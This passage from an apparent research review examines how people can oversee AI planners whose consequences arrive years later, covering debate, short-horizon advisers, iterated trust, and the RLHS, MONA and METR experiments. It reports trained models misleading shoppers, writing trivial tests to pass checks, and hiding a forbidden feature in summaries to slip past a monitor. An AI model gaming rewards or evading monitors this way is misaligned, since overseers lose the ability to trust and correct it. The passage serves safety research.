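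This increased how much material a person could supervise, but it did nothing about delay. Every page of the book already existed, so anyone who doubted a summary could check it by reading for a few days. The engineer can split "how fast will this pipe corrode?" into questions about soil, coating and road salt, but one of those questions is how much salt the roads department will spread eight years from now. Splitting that further produces questions about winters and budgets that nobody can look up. She ends up with a forecast, which may be good enough. In the earlier maintenance example, she only had to know that a skipped day would lose more than 1 unit.

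Splitting can also give the wrong result when nobody thinks of the right question, such as the one about de-icing chemicals in Calgary, even if all 10,000 answers in the tree are correct. AI assistants might raise the missing question, and if Christiano was right that they can learn whatever the planner learns, they should at least raise everything the planner has taken into account. But the assistants may all be copies of one model with the same blind spots, so their errors would add up instead of cancelling out. Some judgements may also be impossible to split. An engineer with thirty years' experience may distrust a plan for reasons she can't break into steps, and the method would lose any useful information in her distrust.

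### Debate

In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) notes that the 2018 analysis assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. This is a serious limitation because an honest debater might need far more computation to defend the truth than anyone could supply.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, treats solving a problem as a long computation that sometimes consults human judgement. It proves that debate rules can be designed so that the debater with the right answer can convince the judge using not much more computation than it takes to find the answer, and so that the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the computation gets. If two AIs argue over a contract, for example,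 a person might need to see only a few sentences of it, regardless of its length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also extended the result to human judgements that vary by chance, and formalized the main theorem of that part in Lean 4, software that checks proofs mechanically.

A simplified debate shows how so little judging can be enough. One debater forecasts the state of the water network on each of the next 3,650 days, and the other disputes the final state. The judge asks both for the state at the halfway point. If they agree on it, their dispute lies in the second half; if not, it lies in the first. Each question halves the period, and since log₂ 3,650 is about 11.8, twelve questions narrow the dispute from ten years to a single day. The debaters agree about the network that morning and disagree about it that evening, so the judge has to rule only on that day. If the forecast for year ten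 is false, the forecast change on at least one day must be false, and the honest debater can lead the judge to it.

A person who can judge one-day plans therefore seems able to settle a ten-year question, but the day in dispute may be years away. Suppose the debaters agree on how thick the pipe wall will be one morning in 2033 but disagree on how much metal it will lose by evening. The engineer can't measure the loss, so she has to rely on what she believes about corrosion. If she doesn't know that road salt matters, she may rule for the debater who leaves it out.

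The theorems do not cover this case, because their standard of correctness is human judgement. They guarantee, roughly, that the debate reaches the answer the engineer would have reached if she had had time to judge every step of the computation herself, but not that her judgements are true of real pipes. Debate still helps when the dispute depends on evidence available now. A debater could point to a similar main that failed in another town, or say where to take a soil sample.

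Long arguments cause another difficulty, the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater may construct an argument with a flaw that is very hard to find. Its honest opponent might be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to say which of several thousand steps contains the flaw. The halving procedure avoids this only because it assumes that the honest debater can work out the correct state of the network at every point.

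In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate* to deal with such arguments. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each a probability and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. The researchers prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses if the argument is stable, which roughly means that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion much.

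Arguments about distant outcomes can easily be unstable. Suppose the deferral succeeds only if the main survives each of 3,650 days. If the risk of a burst is 1 in 10,000 per day, the chance of surviving all ten years is 0.9999³⁶⁵⁰, or about 69%, but if the risk is 2 in 10,000, the chance is about 48%. To tell these two risks apart with any confidence, the estimator would need around 60,000 days of records, which is more than 160 years for one main or a year each for 160 similar ones. The prover can sometimes make a stable argument instead, for instance from how often mains with walls this thin have burst within ten years elsewhere, but only if somebody has those records.

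*How to Avoid Debate* studies a further variation that replaces the two debaters with a single prover. It covers the same kind of computation, which can consult an outside source of answers, so someone must still supply the answer about 2033.

### An adviser that wants only today's approval

It may also be possible to make the planner safer to consult. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith describes someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. She asks a powerful AI for a plan, then for next steps as events unfold. The AI cares only about the immediate reward she gives each suggestion, and it isn't powerful enough to seize control of that reward.

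Carlsmith thinks this may work, because people can often recognize a good step that they couldn't have thought of. If she recognizes good steps reliably, the AI's best way to earn today's reward is to suggest steps that actually lead to a billion dollars. The AI would look a year ahead only because she rewards suggestions that do, so it would still lack the motive to scheme that can come with long-term goals. He suggests thinking of it as a succession of separate agents, each concerned with a very short period. In MONA, Farquhar and colleagues propose training a planner on its supervisor's foresight, which is one way to try to build such an adviser.

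Carlsmith also considers an AI that can fool its supervisor. If it can persuade her to reward plans that won't work, it will produce attractive plans that fail, rather than plans for taking power. At the utility, this would be like losing a main, as Calgary did while staying in charge of its water, rather than losing control of the reservoirs.

The business example is easier than the engineer's problem because monthly sales figures will often reveal a bad step in time for the next suggestion to correct it, whereas a corroding pipe may show no sign of trouble for years. But it is also harder, because a billion dollars is a narrow target, and Carlsmith points out that "the drinking water next year is not poisoned" is a much broader one. Many maintenance plans would keep the water running, so the engineer may be able to reject any plan she doubts and still find a good one.

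Carlsmith lists four reasons why someone might stay pessimistic. Some tasks may be too hard even to check, let alone do. Developers may not control an AI's goals well enough to make it care only about immediate reward. Someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term adviser into a dangerous long-term agent, a worry Carlsmith shares. And such advisers may not keep up with AIs trained directly on long-term goals.

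The engineer would have trouble checking advice to defer the inspection, because an adviser that wants her approval can recommend waiting whenever she sees nothing wrong with it. Carlsmith has in mind a more limited use for such systems in research on making AI safe. They could look for bugs, run short experiments and write papers, while people reason for themselves about the long-term effects. He acknowledges that developers will want more. For example, a company that trains a chatbot to be harmless, even on short conversations, wants it to refuse to help build a bomb that would go off in ten years.

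### People as strategists, AI as engineers

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in late 2022 that people could keep long-term strategy for themselves without losing much. Their essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, distinguishes work that others can evaluate on its own merits, such as a piece of software, from strategies that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried them out. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing against a firm made up entirely of AI, and they doubt that the all-AI firm would have much of an advantage.

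An AI adviser to a human executive would have to explain how a decision improves something people can measure, such as how selling at a loss would gain market share. An AI chief executive might follow a strategy that has no short explanation and pays off only if the firm sticks to it to the end. A chess program's reason for sacrificing its queen can also lack a short explanation, because it may consist of an enormous tree of moves and replies. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work outside games.

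They argue this mainly from the limits of foresight. A sophisticated weather model beats simple rules by a wide margin a few days ahead, but its advantage disappears as the forecast gets longer, because uncertainty outweighs the extra skill. They expect the same in business and politics. They also cite Swedish army tests in which the heads of firms with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors about 1.2. If processing information were the key to leadership, they say, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

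They also expected training to favour short tasks. If every step carries some chance of a dead end, an agent's chance of reaching a reward falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 1% chance of a dead end per step, an agent gets through 100 steps 37% of the time but through 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 tries. That problem is real, but the prediction is dated, because since 2022 developers have made reinforcement learning on longer tasks a large part of training language models.

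In a footnote, Barak and Edelman discuss a case much like the water main. They count designing a bridge as a short-term task, even though the bridge has to stand for decades, because engineers can test the design for strength before anyone builds it. By the same reasoning, an AI could design new pipes for the utility wherever good tests of durability exist. The town would keep the decisions that lack such tests, including which old mains to leave uninspected, and the engineer would make them with no more foresight than she has now.

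Barak and Edelman would answer that a long-term AI couldn't predict much further ahead. That may be true of elections and markets, where many people react to each other, but it's less convincing for corrosion, which is slow and fairly predictable once someone knows the chemistry. One reader of the essay objected more broadly that the argument from chaos applies to systems that settle into a stable pattern. Wealth and technology have kept accumulating for centuries, and a planner good at accumulating them could gain a lasting advantage without predicting the details.

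### How a short-term AI could acquire long-term aims

Christiano replied in the comments. He agreed that AI would probably have its greatest advantage on short, well-defined tasks, and that concentrating on them could considerably delay the most dangerous problems. The figures on chief executives didn't convince him, because firms choose executives imperfectly and their experience matters a lot. He mainly disagreed with the assumption that an AI would have long-term goals only if developers wanted it to plan far ahead, and he described two other ways it could get them.

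A company might have an AI write its software. Managers can judge the code by reading it and the AI's explanation, or they can run it and see what happens in the first hour. Running it usually tells them more, so competition pushes them towards it. But rewarding the first hour's results also rewards software that hides signs of trouble, alters logs or fakes reports from users. Weeks later somebody notices, and the developers add these cases to the training data as examples of what not to do. The AI may learn from them not to tamper, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that people would catch later. In the second case, the developers' correction has given the AI a longer horizon, because it now has to care about what people will find out in several weeks' time.

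Selection alone could have the same effect. Christiano imagines that 5% of AI systems have long-term goals and 95% have short-term ones. Suppose each round of late checks eliminates 90% of the short-term systems, which tamper whenever it benefits them that day, and 10% of the long-term systems, which are more careful. Out of 100 systems, an average of 9.5 short-term and 4.5 long-term systems would remain after the first round. The share with long-term goals would rise from 5% to 32%, and to 81% after a second round. These rates are invented, but the share would rise as long as the checks caught careless systems more often than careful ones.

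The second way is deceptive alignment, which could arise from almost any long-term goal, because an AI can protect its goal from change by doing well in training. Christiano estimated a chance of about 25% that deceptive alignment would soon become a serious problem that simple fixes wouldn't solve. He "wildly" guessed a 40% chance that tampering would be a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time.

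One reply was that companies would notice an AI's tampering unless it was hidden almost perfectly, because the damage would reduce profits and managers would act. Christiano expected them to act, but feared that they would choose the quick fix of training on whatever they had caught. Barak suggested dividing the work among separately trained AIs, so that one writes code and another is rewarded for finding bugs. He also suggested approving only changes that promise a measurable improvement.

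Christiano wanted people to build such arrangements, but he wasn't sure how far they would work. He compared them to laypeople supervising senior software engineers at Amazon who argue over each other's proposals and care only about looking good that day. He thought that people trust experts because of their long track records, and that a layperson has little hope of settling a technical argument between two experts. An AI that makes ten-year maintenance plans doesn't have such a track record yet.

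The engineer's rating of a ten-year plan does not fit neatly into either of Barak and Edelman's categories, because the planner gets its reward today for effects that she predicts will occur years later. Edelman later called an agent that earns reward for predicted long-term consequences "an interesting middle ground", though it seemed to him closer to a long-term agent.

### Trusting a little further each time

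A town could extend its trust gradually instead of going from one-day plans to ten-year plans in a single step. Once a supervisor has proved reliable on plans of up to a year, the town would rely on it for two-year plans and use it to help check a successor that judges four-year plans.

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer argued that the first AI system used for alignment research needn't be smarter than the best human researchers. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who hold that an AI capable of solving the alignment problem would be too dangerous to trust before someone had solved it. In his view, AI agents would be enough if people could trust them with machine-learning research tasks that take a person a year. Large numbers of these agents could build a slightly more capable and trustworthy successor, which would do the same in turn, so no system would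 have to align one vastly smarter than itself.

An obvious objection is that this only splits one huge distribution shift into many small ones. Clymer answered that as systems become more capable, their work gets harder to check, but they also make more effort available for checking it. He thought the main open question was whether an AI trained on one-year research tasks would behave as well on other, fairly similar tasks, or would scheme once it thought nobody was watching closely. He considered the arguments too messy to justify high confidence that it would scheme.

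A critic replied that some alignment may be lost at every step. If it has a 98% chance of surviving each step, it has a 78% chance of surviving twelve steps and a 49% chance of surviving thirty-five. The critic also doubted that anyone had a system good enough to start from, and said that Anthropic's model Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. A program can detect when an AI cheats by changing the tests, but it's much harder to tell whether a research proposal will make the next AI easier to oversee or help it escape oversight. Skill at one step may also be of little use at the next. For example, an overseer that never makes up facts might be no better at stopping another AI from flattering its users.

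The 98% figure holds only if the risk at each step is independent, which it isn't when a system has a hidden motive. If the first system behaves well only to win trust, it can pass every check and then help decide which successors pass. Twelve steps would then protect the town no better than one. Gaps in knowledge can also pass from one supervisor to the next. If each supervisor learns from its predecessor's ratings, and the first one's ratings don't account for road salt, the twelfth's may not either.

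But a more capable supervisor may also notice mistakes that its predecessor missed. Let *e*ₖ be the error of the *k*th supervisor, *c* the fraction of that error that its successor ends up with, and δ the new error that each step adds:

*e*ₖ₊₁ = *c* × *e*ₖ + δ

If the error starts at zero and each step adds 1 new unit, the total error after twelve steps is about 2 units when *c* is 0.5, 12 units when *c* is 1, and more than 250 units when *c* is 1.5. Much of the disagreement between Clymer and his critic is about *c*. Clymer expects the growing effort spent on oversight to keep *c* low, while the critic expects new kinds of problems to appear faster than old skills can deal with them.

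Long plans also raise the question of what to check each step against. Going from one day to ten years takes about twelve doublings. If the town wants real outcomes at each horizon before relying on the next, it must wait for the results of five-year plans before trusting anyone with ten-year ones, even if it starts all the tests on the same day. Short steps would then shorten the wait by only about half compared with testing ten-year plans directly. The town can go faster by accepting an earlier supervisor's opinion in place of an outcome, but then nothing at that step would reveal a mistake that both supervisors make.

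Clymer's version could go much faster because each step is an increase in capability, and its one-year tasks are ones that would take a person a year. An AI might finish such a task in a few days and produce working code. But if the product is a successor that people will rely on for a decade, the consequence horizon is still ten years, however quickly the AI builds it.

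## Experiments on approval given before and after the consequences

Anyone who extends trust in steps has to decide each time whether to wait for outcomes or accept a forecast of them. Two groups published training experiments on this choice in January 2025, and their recommendations seem to conflict. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, want raters to see the consequences of an AI's advice, or a simulation of them, before rating it. Farquhar and colleagues, who developed MONA, want to keep the consequences out of the ratings.

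### A shop assistant that learned to mislead

Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot to advise customers of an online shop. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution and have three to choose from. The chatbot can see each television's price and a list of eight features, some of which are unspecified. The customer can't see the features, so she has to ask.

The researchers scored each purchase by its *true utility*. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something without the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, if the required feature is 8K resolution and the two TVs that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

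A customer who rates the chatbot straight after the conversation is rating her own forecast of the purchase. Let *U*(*s*) be how well things will turn out for her if the facts are *s*. Let *b*(*s*) be the probability she gives those facts after the conversation, and *p*(*s*) the probability that a separate model of the world gives them. In simplified form, the definitions are

foresight value = Σ *b*(*s*) × *U*(*s*)

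hindsight value = Σ *p*(*s*) × *U*(*s*)

The foresight and hindsight values differ only in whose probabilities they use: the customer's for foresight and the world model's for hindsight. Suppose a TV is worth +1 to a customer if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't, and the world model puts the chance that it does at 30%. If the chatbot raises her estimate from 30% to 90%, the foresight value rises from −0.4 to +0.8, while the hindsight value stays at −0.4. Training on her immediate rating therefore rewards the chatbot for raising her expectations.

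Collecting thousands of ratings from real shoppers would have been slow, so a larger language model simulated the customers. It consulted two versions of the chatbot, decided what to buy from each, and chose the service it preferred. In the hindsight condition, it was told whether its purchase had the required feature before choosing. The researchers compared the model's preferences with those of 30 human participants in each of ten scenarios. The model's preference matched the majority's in all ten, which is encouraging, though ten scenarios is a small sample.

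They then trained a small model, Llama-2-7b, on 10,000 such comparisons, using a standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by a large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers of the first chatbot would on average have been better off buying nothing. As training went on, their true utility fell while their satisfaction rose. In one conversation, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback told a customer that a $1,010 television had 8K resolution, although the listing didn't specify it. The hindsight-trained version recommended the $1,438 set, which did have 8K resolution.

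The pattern was similar for chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses. It also appeared with a second training method, which adjusts the chatbot directly from the comparisons without building a reward model, though true utility fell only to −0.51. The drop may have been smaller because the standard method searches harder for answers that the reward model overrates.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested the same chatbots trained on immediate feedback for indifference to the truth, and argues that this kind of training systematically produces such indifference. It extends the earlier finding to new tests, but it reused the trained models rather than independently repeating the training.

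### Two hundred shoppers

The researchers next tested the chatbots on 200 participants recruited online, giving each one a shopping scenario with a required feature. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on hindsight feedback. Participants could ask about the feature or the price, then decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, which the researchers used to measure regret.

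| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating (1–5) | Hindsight rating (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots score almost the same in the first column but clearly differ in the second, so a manager who had only the first column's ratings might have kept the worse one. For the hindsight-trained chatbot, customers' immediate ratings also correlated with how well they had actually done, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the other chatbot.

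Near-term approval was informative about one system and nearly useless for the other, although the same kind of people gave it in the same setting. Only the second system's training had given it a reason to influence the rating. An engineer who has judged honest pumping plans well may therefore be less reliable on plans from a planner trained on her approval, even if the plans cover the same period.

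However, the study makes hindsight unusually easy, because most of the outcome depended on one fact that the researchers could reveal in a sentence. The participants also worked from requirements the researchers had assigned, and they had no television to use afterwards.

Even in hindsight, a customer may not discover what a chatbot left out. In another scenario, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 one, and she bought it. She had no reason to be unhappy with the advice afterwards, because the racks were adjustable and she never found out about the cheaper model. Her purchase scored 0.81 on the researchers' formula, so the loss was modest. But when evaluators learn only how the chosen option turned out, they can end up rewarding a planner for hiding the others. For example, if a town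 replaces one main and it holds, the engineer still doesn't learn whether the money would have been better spent on another.

### Why a rough simulation can be enough

In the last row of the training table, the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes. Its simulations were less accurate than the large model's, but training on them still turned a large loss for customers into a small gain.

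Honest advice can get a higher average score than dishonest advice even if the simulator is wrong fairly often. Suppose the simulator correctly reports whether a television has 8K resolution 80% of the time, and the customer gives a rating of +1 for a reported success and −1 for a reported failure. Recommending a suitable set then gets an average rating of 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, and recommending an unsuitable one gets −0.6. The simulator's errors make the feedback noisier, so training needs more examples.

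This works only if the sales pitch is left out of the simulator's prompt. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving out the conversation, so that nothing the chatbot says to the customer can affect the simulated facts. If the pitch were included and made the simulator report an unsuitable set as suitable 90% of the time, the false claim would score 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, which is more than honest advice scores, so training would favour the false claim.

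But keeping the planner's words from the simulator doesn't prevent every error. A simulator of the water network that leaves out road salt will overrate every plan to defer an inspection, however the planner describes it. The overrating grows with the number of plans compared, as with the engineer who picked the best-rated of many plans, and the shop's chatbot had only three products to choose from.

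### Rewarding one step at a time

MONA is for planners that act several times, where an early action can change how someone measures the later results. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the score for an action includes the rewards that follow it, so training learns the *V*(*s′*) of the earlier value equation from what happens next. MONA puts an overseer's judgement in its place:

MONA score = today's reward + overseer's estimate of how much the action helps later

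The planner still learns to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful. In practice, developers cut each recorded episode into single steps, add the overseer's rating to each, and train on every step as if nothing followed it.

Farquhar and colleagues analyse the resulting incentives with a causal diagram. Under ordinary training, a planner can gain by controlling every later state and reward, whereas under MONA it can gain only by controlling the next state and the rating it gets for the current step. So it has no reason to prepare in March to cheat in June, though it does have a reason to impress the overseer in March.

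### What ordinary training learned

To test this, the researchers built three environments where a planner could cheat in two or more steps. In each, they trained some systems with MONA and others with ordinary reinforcement learning, using identical ratings. The two methods differed only in how reward flowed from later steps back to earlier ones.

In the first environment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model rated the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model had learned to exploit this gap. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. It scored lower during training but did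 better on a separate set of good tests not used in training.

Both models started with instructions to act as a bad programmer, because the original model was already too good at these problems for training to improve it. This setup makes the comparison clearer but less like ordinary software work.

The second environment was a set of invented loan applications. In the training data, the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, and it agreed with the applicant's finances 70% of the time. The model first summarized the application, while a monitor penalized any reference to nationality. It then read only its own summary and accepted or rejected the loan.

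A right decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that used only the finances, and was therefore right at most 70% of the time, could average at most 0.4. The ordinary model beat this limit while its average monitor penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. For the same income and expenses, it described a Welsh woman's debts as very low and an English woman's finances as needing careful consideration. Switching only the nationality on an application sharply lowered the ordinary model's score but made no difference to the MONA model's score, which was about 0.4.

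A mistake in one run suggests that the monitor did not teach the ordinary model to be secretive. The researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the model gained by mentioning nationality, and it still used the hidden code. They think it already tended not to mention nationality before training began. The experiment shows that a model can have a clean monitoring record and still engage in the forbidden behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about what causes the concealment.

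The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push in both and collect two rewards. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates for neural-network agents from the original team's released data.

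| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did what the designers intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, with near-ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues also started an agent with the habit of always blocking the camera, and training with MONA removed the habit. This suggests that MONA works by removing the reward for cheating, and that it can work even after the agent has discovered the trick.

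The experiments also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized. Longer horizons helped agents that had poor guidance from the overseer, but beyond some length the agents began to block the camera. When blocking it took more boxes, and therefore more steps, agents could optimize over longer horizons without doing so. In a real town, nobody knows in advance how many steps the shortest way of cheating takes, so the developers would have to guess a low number.

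Another environment produced no clear result. The team expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to take turns winning auctions at very low prices, and expected MONA to prevent this. The bidders tried various ways of coordinating but settled on normal competitive bidding under both methods. The successful demonstrations used environments that the researchers designed to reward cheating, so they cannot show how often cheating would be rewarded elsewhere.

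### When outcomes leak back into approval

A town with a good simulator might use it to play out the rest of a plan and show the MONA overseer the result before she rates a step. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this with the loan applications. A copy of a language model, kept fixed during training, read each summary and made the loan decision. The score for that decision became the approval for the summary.

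The model again cheated by learning to express nationality through the tone of its summaries, which influenced the fixed copy's decisions. It could exploit the habits of this copy, which stood in for the future, without having to coordinate with its own later behaviour. This is the same problem as the shop's sales pitch reaching the simulator, and it is hard to avoid here because any simulation of the loan decision has to use the summary.

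The researchers describe several ways to produce approval, ordered from safest to least safe. In the safest, the overseer asks whether a step would help her finish the job herself. This is very restrictive because she has to be able to complete the plan. In a less restrictive method, which they used in their main experiments, she predicts how useful the step will be if the AI carries on. She could also delegate the forecast to a prediction market, but traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly forecast a high score, and so raise the approval without telling her why. The next two methods use simulated outcomes, first with the overseer finishing the plan and then with the AI finishing it. In the least safe method, she waits for the real result and uses that, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

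On this scale, the hindsight simulation that worked well in the shop is close to the unsafe end. Farquhar and colleagues class flattering or misleading a customer as a *single-step* hack, since one answer is enough to win an undeserved rating, and they agree that hindsight addresses this problem. But they object that hindsight also rewards multi-step hacks. For very capable future systems, they would rather use foresight and deal with single-step hacks by giving the overseer better help.

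### The limits of the overseer's foresight

MONA's planner learns about the distant future only from the overseer, so it picks up her mistakes. If she underestimates the harm of skipping maintenance, as in the earlier example, the planner will keep skipping it. Later bursts cannot correct the planner, because MONA is designed not to train on them.

The planner can still do better than the expert. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA planner does at least as well as the expert if the approval equals the true long-run value of handing the job back to the expert after the current step. Suppose an engineer usually repairs a leaking joint for 4 units and leaves a network worth 10 under her normal management. The planner proposes a clamp that costs 2 and leaves a network worth 9. The repair is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and the clamp 9 − 2 = 7, so the planner uses the clamp.

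The proof assumes that the planner's valuations are right. If clamps corrode in this soil and the network will be worth only 5, the clamp is worth 3, and she does worse than she would have by following her habits. Predicting her own way of working well gives her a guaranteed minimum, but for a ten-year plan she may not have even that.

Using MONA also means losing good plans that nobody can understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a brilliant move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder. A MONA planner would have been very unlikely to learn that move, because the overseer would have rated it poorly. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they expected developers to be able to find and fix those systems' failures. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a broader review of safety methods, also notes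 the loss of performance and adds that a very powerful agent could still exploit approval.

The overseer did not have to be perfectly accurate in either experiment. In the programming task, her ratings did not account for how much of the problem the tests covered, yet training with MONA still produced good programs. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers added random noise to an ideal overseer's valuations, and even when the noise was large they could find a planning horizon at which the agent did well without cheating. But random errors partly cancel, and neither experiment included a repeated error like the engineer's ignorance of road salt.

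In 2026, Heath replaced the ideal overseer with a learned one. Two simple statistical models estimated how likely each move was to lead to the intended behaviour and to cheating, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run that used calibrated estimates, the agent never blocked the camera to score twice, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the zero cheating rate is weak evidence of safety. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings were run only once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or a cheating one. Training the second model also required someone who could label cheating, whereas MONA is meant for cases in which the overseer can't recognize it.

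### Which one the planner can influence

The two recommendations are compatible once we consider what the planner can influence. In the earlier example, the utility's planner moves leak sensors off an old main in March so that it can neglect the main in June. Suppose moving the sensors takes 1 unit of crew time, neglecting the main saves 5 units, and the hidden damage will eventually cost 20. The town could score the March decision in several ways.

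| How the town scores moving the sensors | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end figures, credited back to March | −1 + 5 | +4 |
| Foresight, when the engineer sees no use in the move | −1 + 0 | −1 |
| Foresight, when the planner persuades her it is worth 3 units | −1 + 3 | +2 |
| Hindsight that includes digging up the main | −1 + 5 − 20 | −16 |

The first two rows correspond to the MONA experiments. Foresight discourages the move as long as the engineer sees no reason for it, even if she suspects nothing. Rewards based on year-end figures, however, encourage the move because the planner has affected what those figures measure.

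The last two rows correspond to the shop. The planner has persuaded the engineer of something false, and an outcome the planner can't influence corrects her. If the town skips the digging and shows her only the year-end figures, her approval in hindsight is +4, the same as in the first row.

Foresight therefore suits cases in which the planner can affect the measurements more easily than it can fool the overseer, and hindsight suits the reverse. It is hard to choose between them for ten-year plans because both kinds of influence are likely. The planner has years to change what people measure, and the engineer relies heavily on its explanation because she can't check the result. Farquhar and colleagues point out that letting the planner argue for its action before she rates it makes single-step hacking more likely, but without the argument she may not understand a ten-year plan well enough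 to rate it.

The postponed inspection is harder still for MONA, because writing "defer" takes only one step and involves no earlier sabotage, so limiting the planner's horizon doesn't help. The quality of the approval for that step depends on how well the engineer knows pipes.

A town could let the engineer learn from outcomes while training the planner only on her forecasts. She might study what happened to deferred mains in other towns, then rate this planner's proposals before seeing their results. This would avoid rewarding the planner for affecting its own measurements, because it had no part in the old cases. If she also learned from this planner's past results, some of that incentive would return, because making those results look good would teach her to approve similar plans. Neither group tested this arrangement.

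### Minutes and a few steps

None of these experiments tested a delay of years. Participants in the shopping study took a median of 4 minutes and 54 seconds to finish the session, including the reveal. The programming and loan tasks had two steps each, and an episode of Camera Dropbox lasted at most 50 steps. The results show how the timing of feedback changes what a system learns when the outcome is soon available, but they do not show that people or simulators can accurately predict distant consequences.

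*ReLiveGym* (2026) uses a longer period, running agents through weeks of replayed real events and giving them the settled outcomes after each simulated day. In one version, the agent receives a record of its past commitments and how they turned out. In another, three agents run side by side, and each day only the commitments of the agent with the best record so far count. This tests whether agents can use frequent hindsight, with much of the feedback arriving the next day. It doesn't test training on a supervisor's approval or outcomes that take years to arrive.

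A result in Liang and colleagues shows roughly how much hindsight a slow process needs. Suppose rewards arrive daily and the rater discounts each day by a factor γ relative to the day before. If she sees the first *N* days after the decision, her estimate of the difference between two policies can be wrong by at most a fraction γᴺ⁺¹ of the largest possible difference. With γ = 0.999, a year of hindsight still leaves a possible error of 69% of that maximum, and ten years leave 2.6%. Reducing it to 10% would take about 2,300 days, or a little over six years. In the shop example, one look was enough because the delivered television showed at once whether the feature was missing.

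## Experiments on transfer from short or easy tasks to long or hard ones

Few supervisors can wait six years before rating a plan, so they will mostly rely on judgement formed on quicker cases. Alfour's thought experiment assumes that this judgement stops working at longer horizons while the planner's skill keeps growing. Researchers have tested parts of both assumptions by measuring the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and whether a judge trained on easy or familiar cases stays accurate on harder or less familiar ones.

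### How long a task an AI can finish

METR's main measure of planners is the time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organization first pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times the successful attempts. It then runs an AI agent on each task, usually six times, and fits a curve to its success rate. If *t* is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

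P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, because the agent's probability of success is one half on a task with *t* = *h*. The parameter β sets how fast that probability falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × 4^(−1/β), so with β = 1 an agent with a 50% horizon of twelve hours has an 80% horizon of three hours.

A model's time horizon averages over very uneven results. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its success on one two-hour task is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

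The estimates have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), but the confidence interval for the second figure runs from 5 to 66 hours. To find the limit of an agent's abilities, METR needs tasks that the agent fails, and the best agents now fail few. Of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 31 take a person eight hours or more. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours with those tasks.

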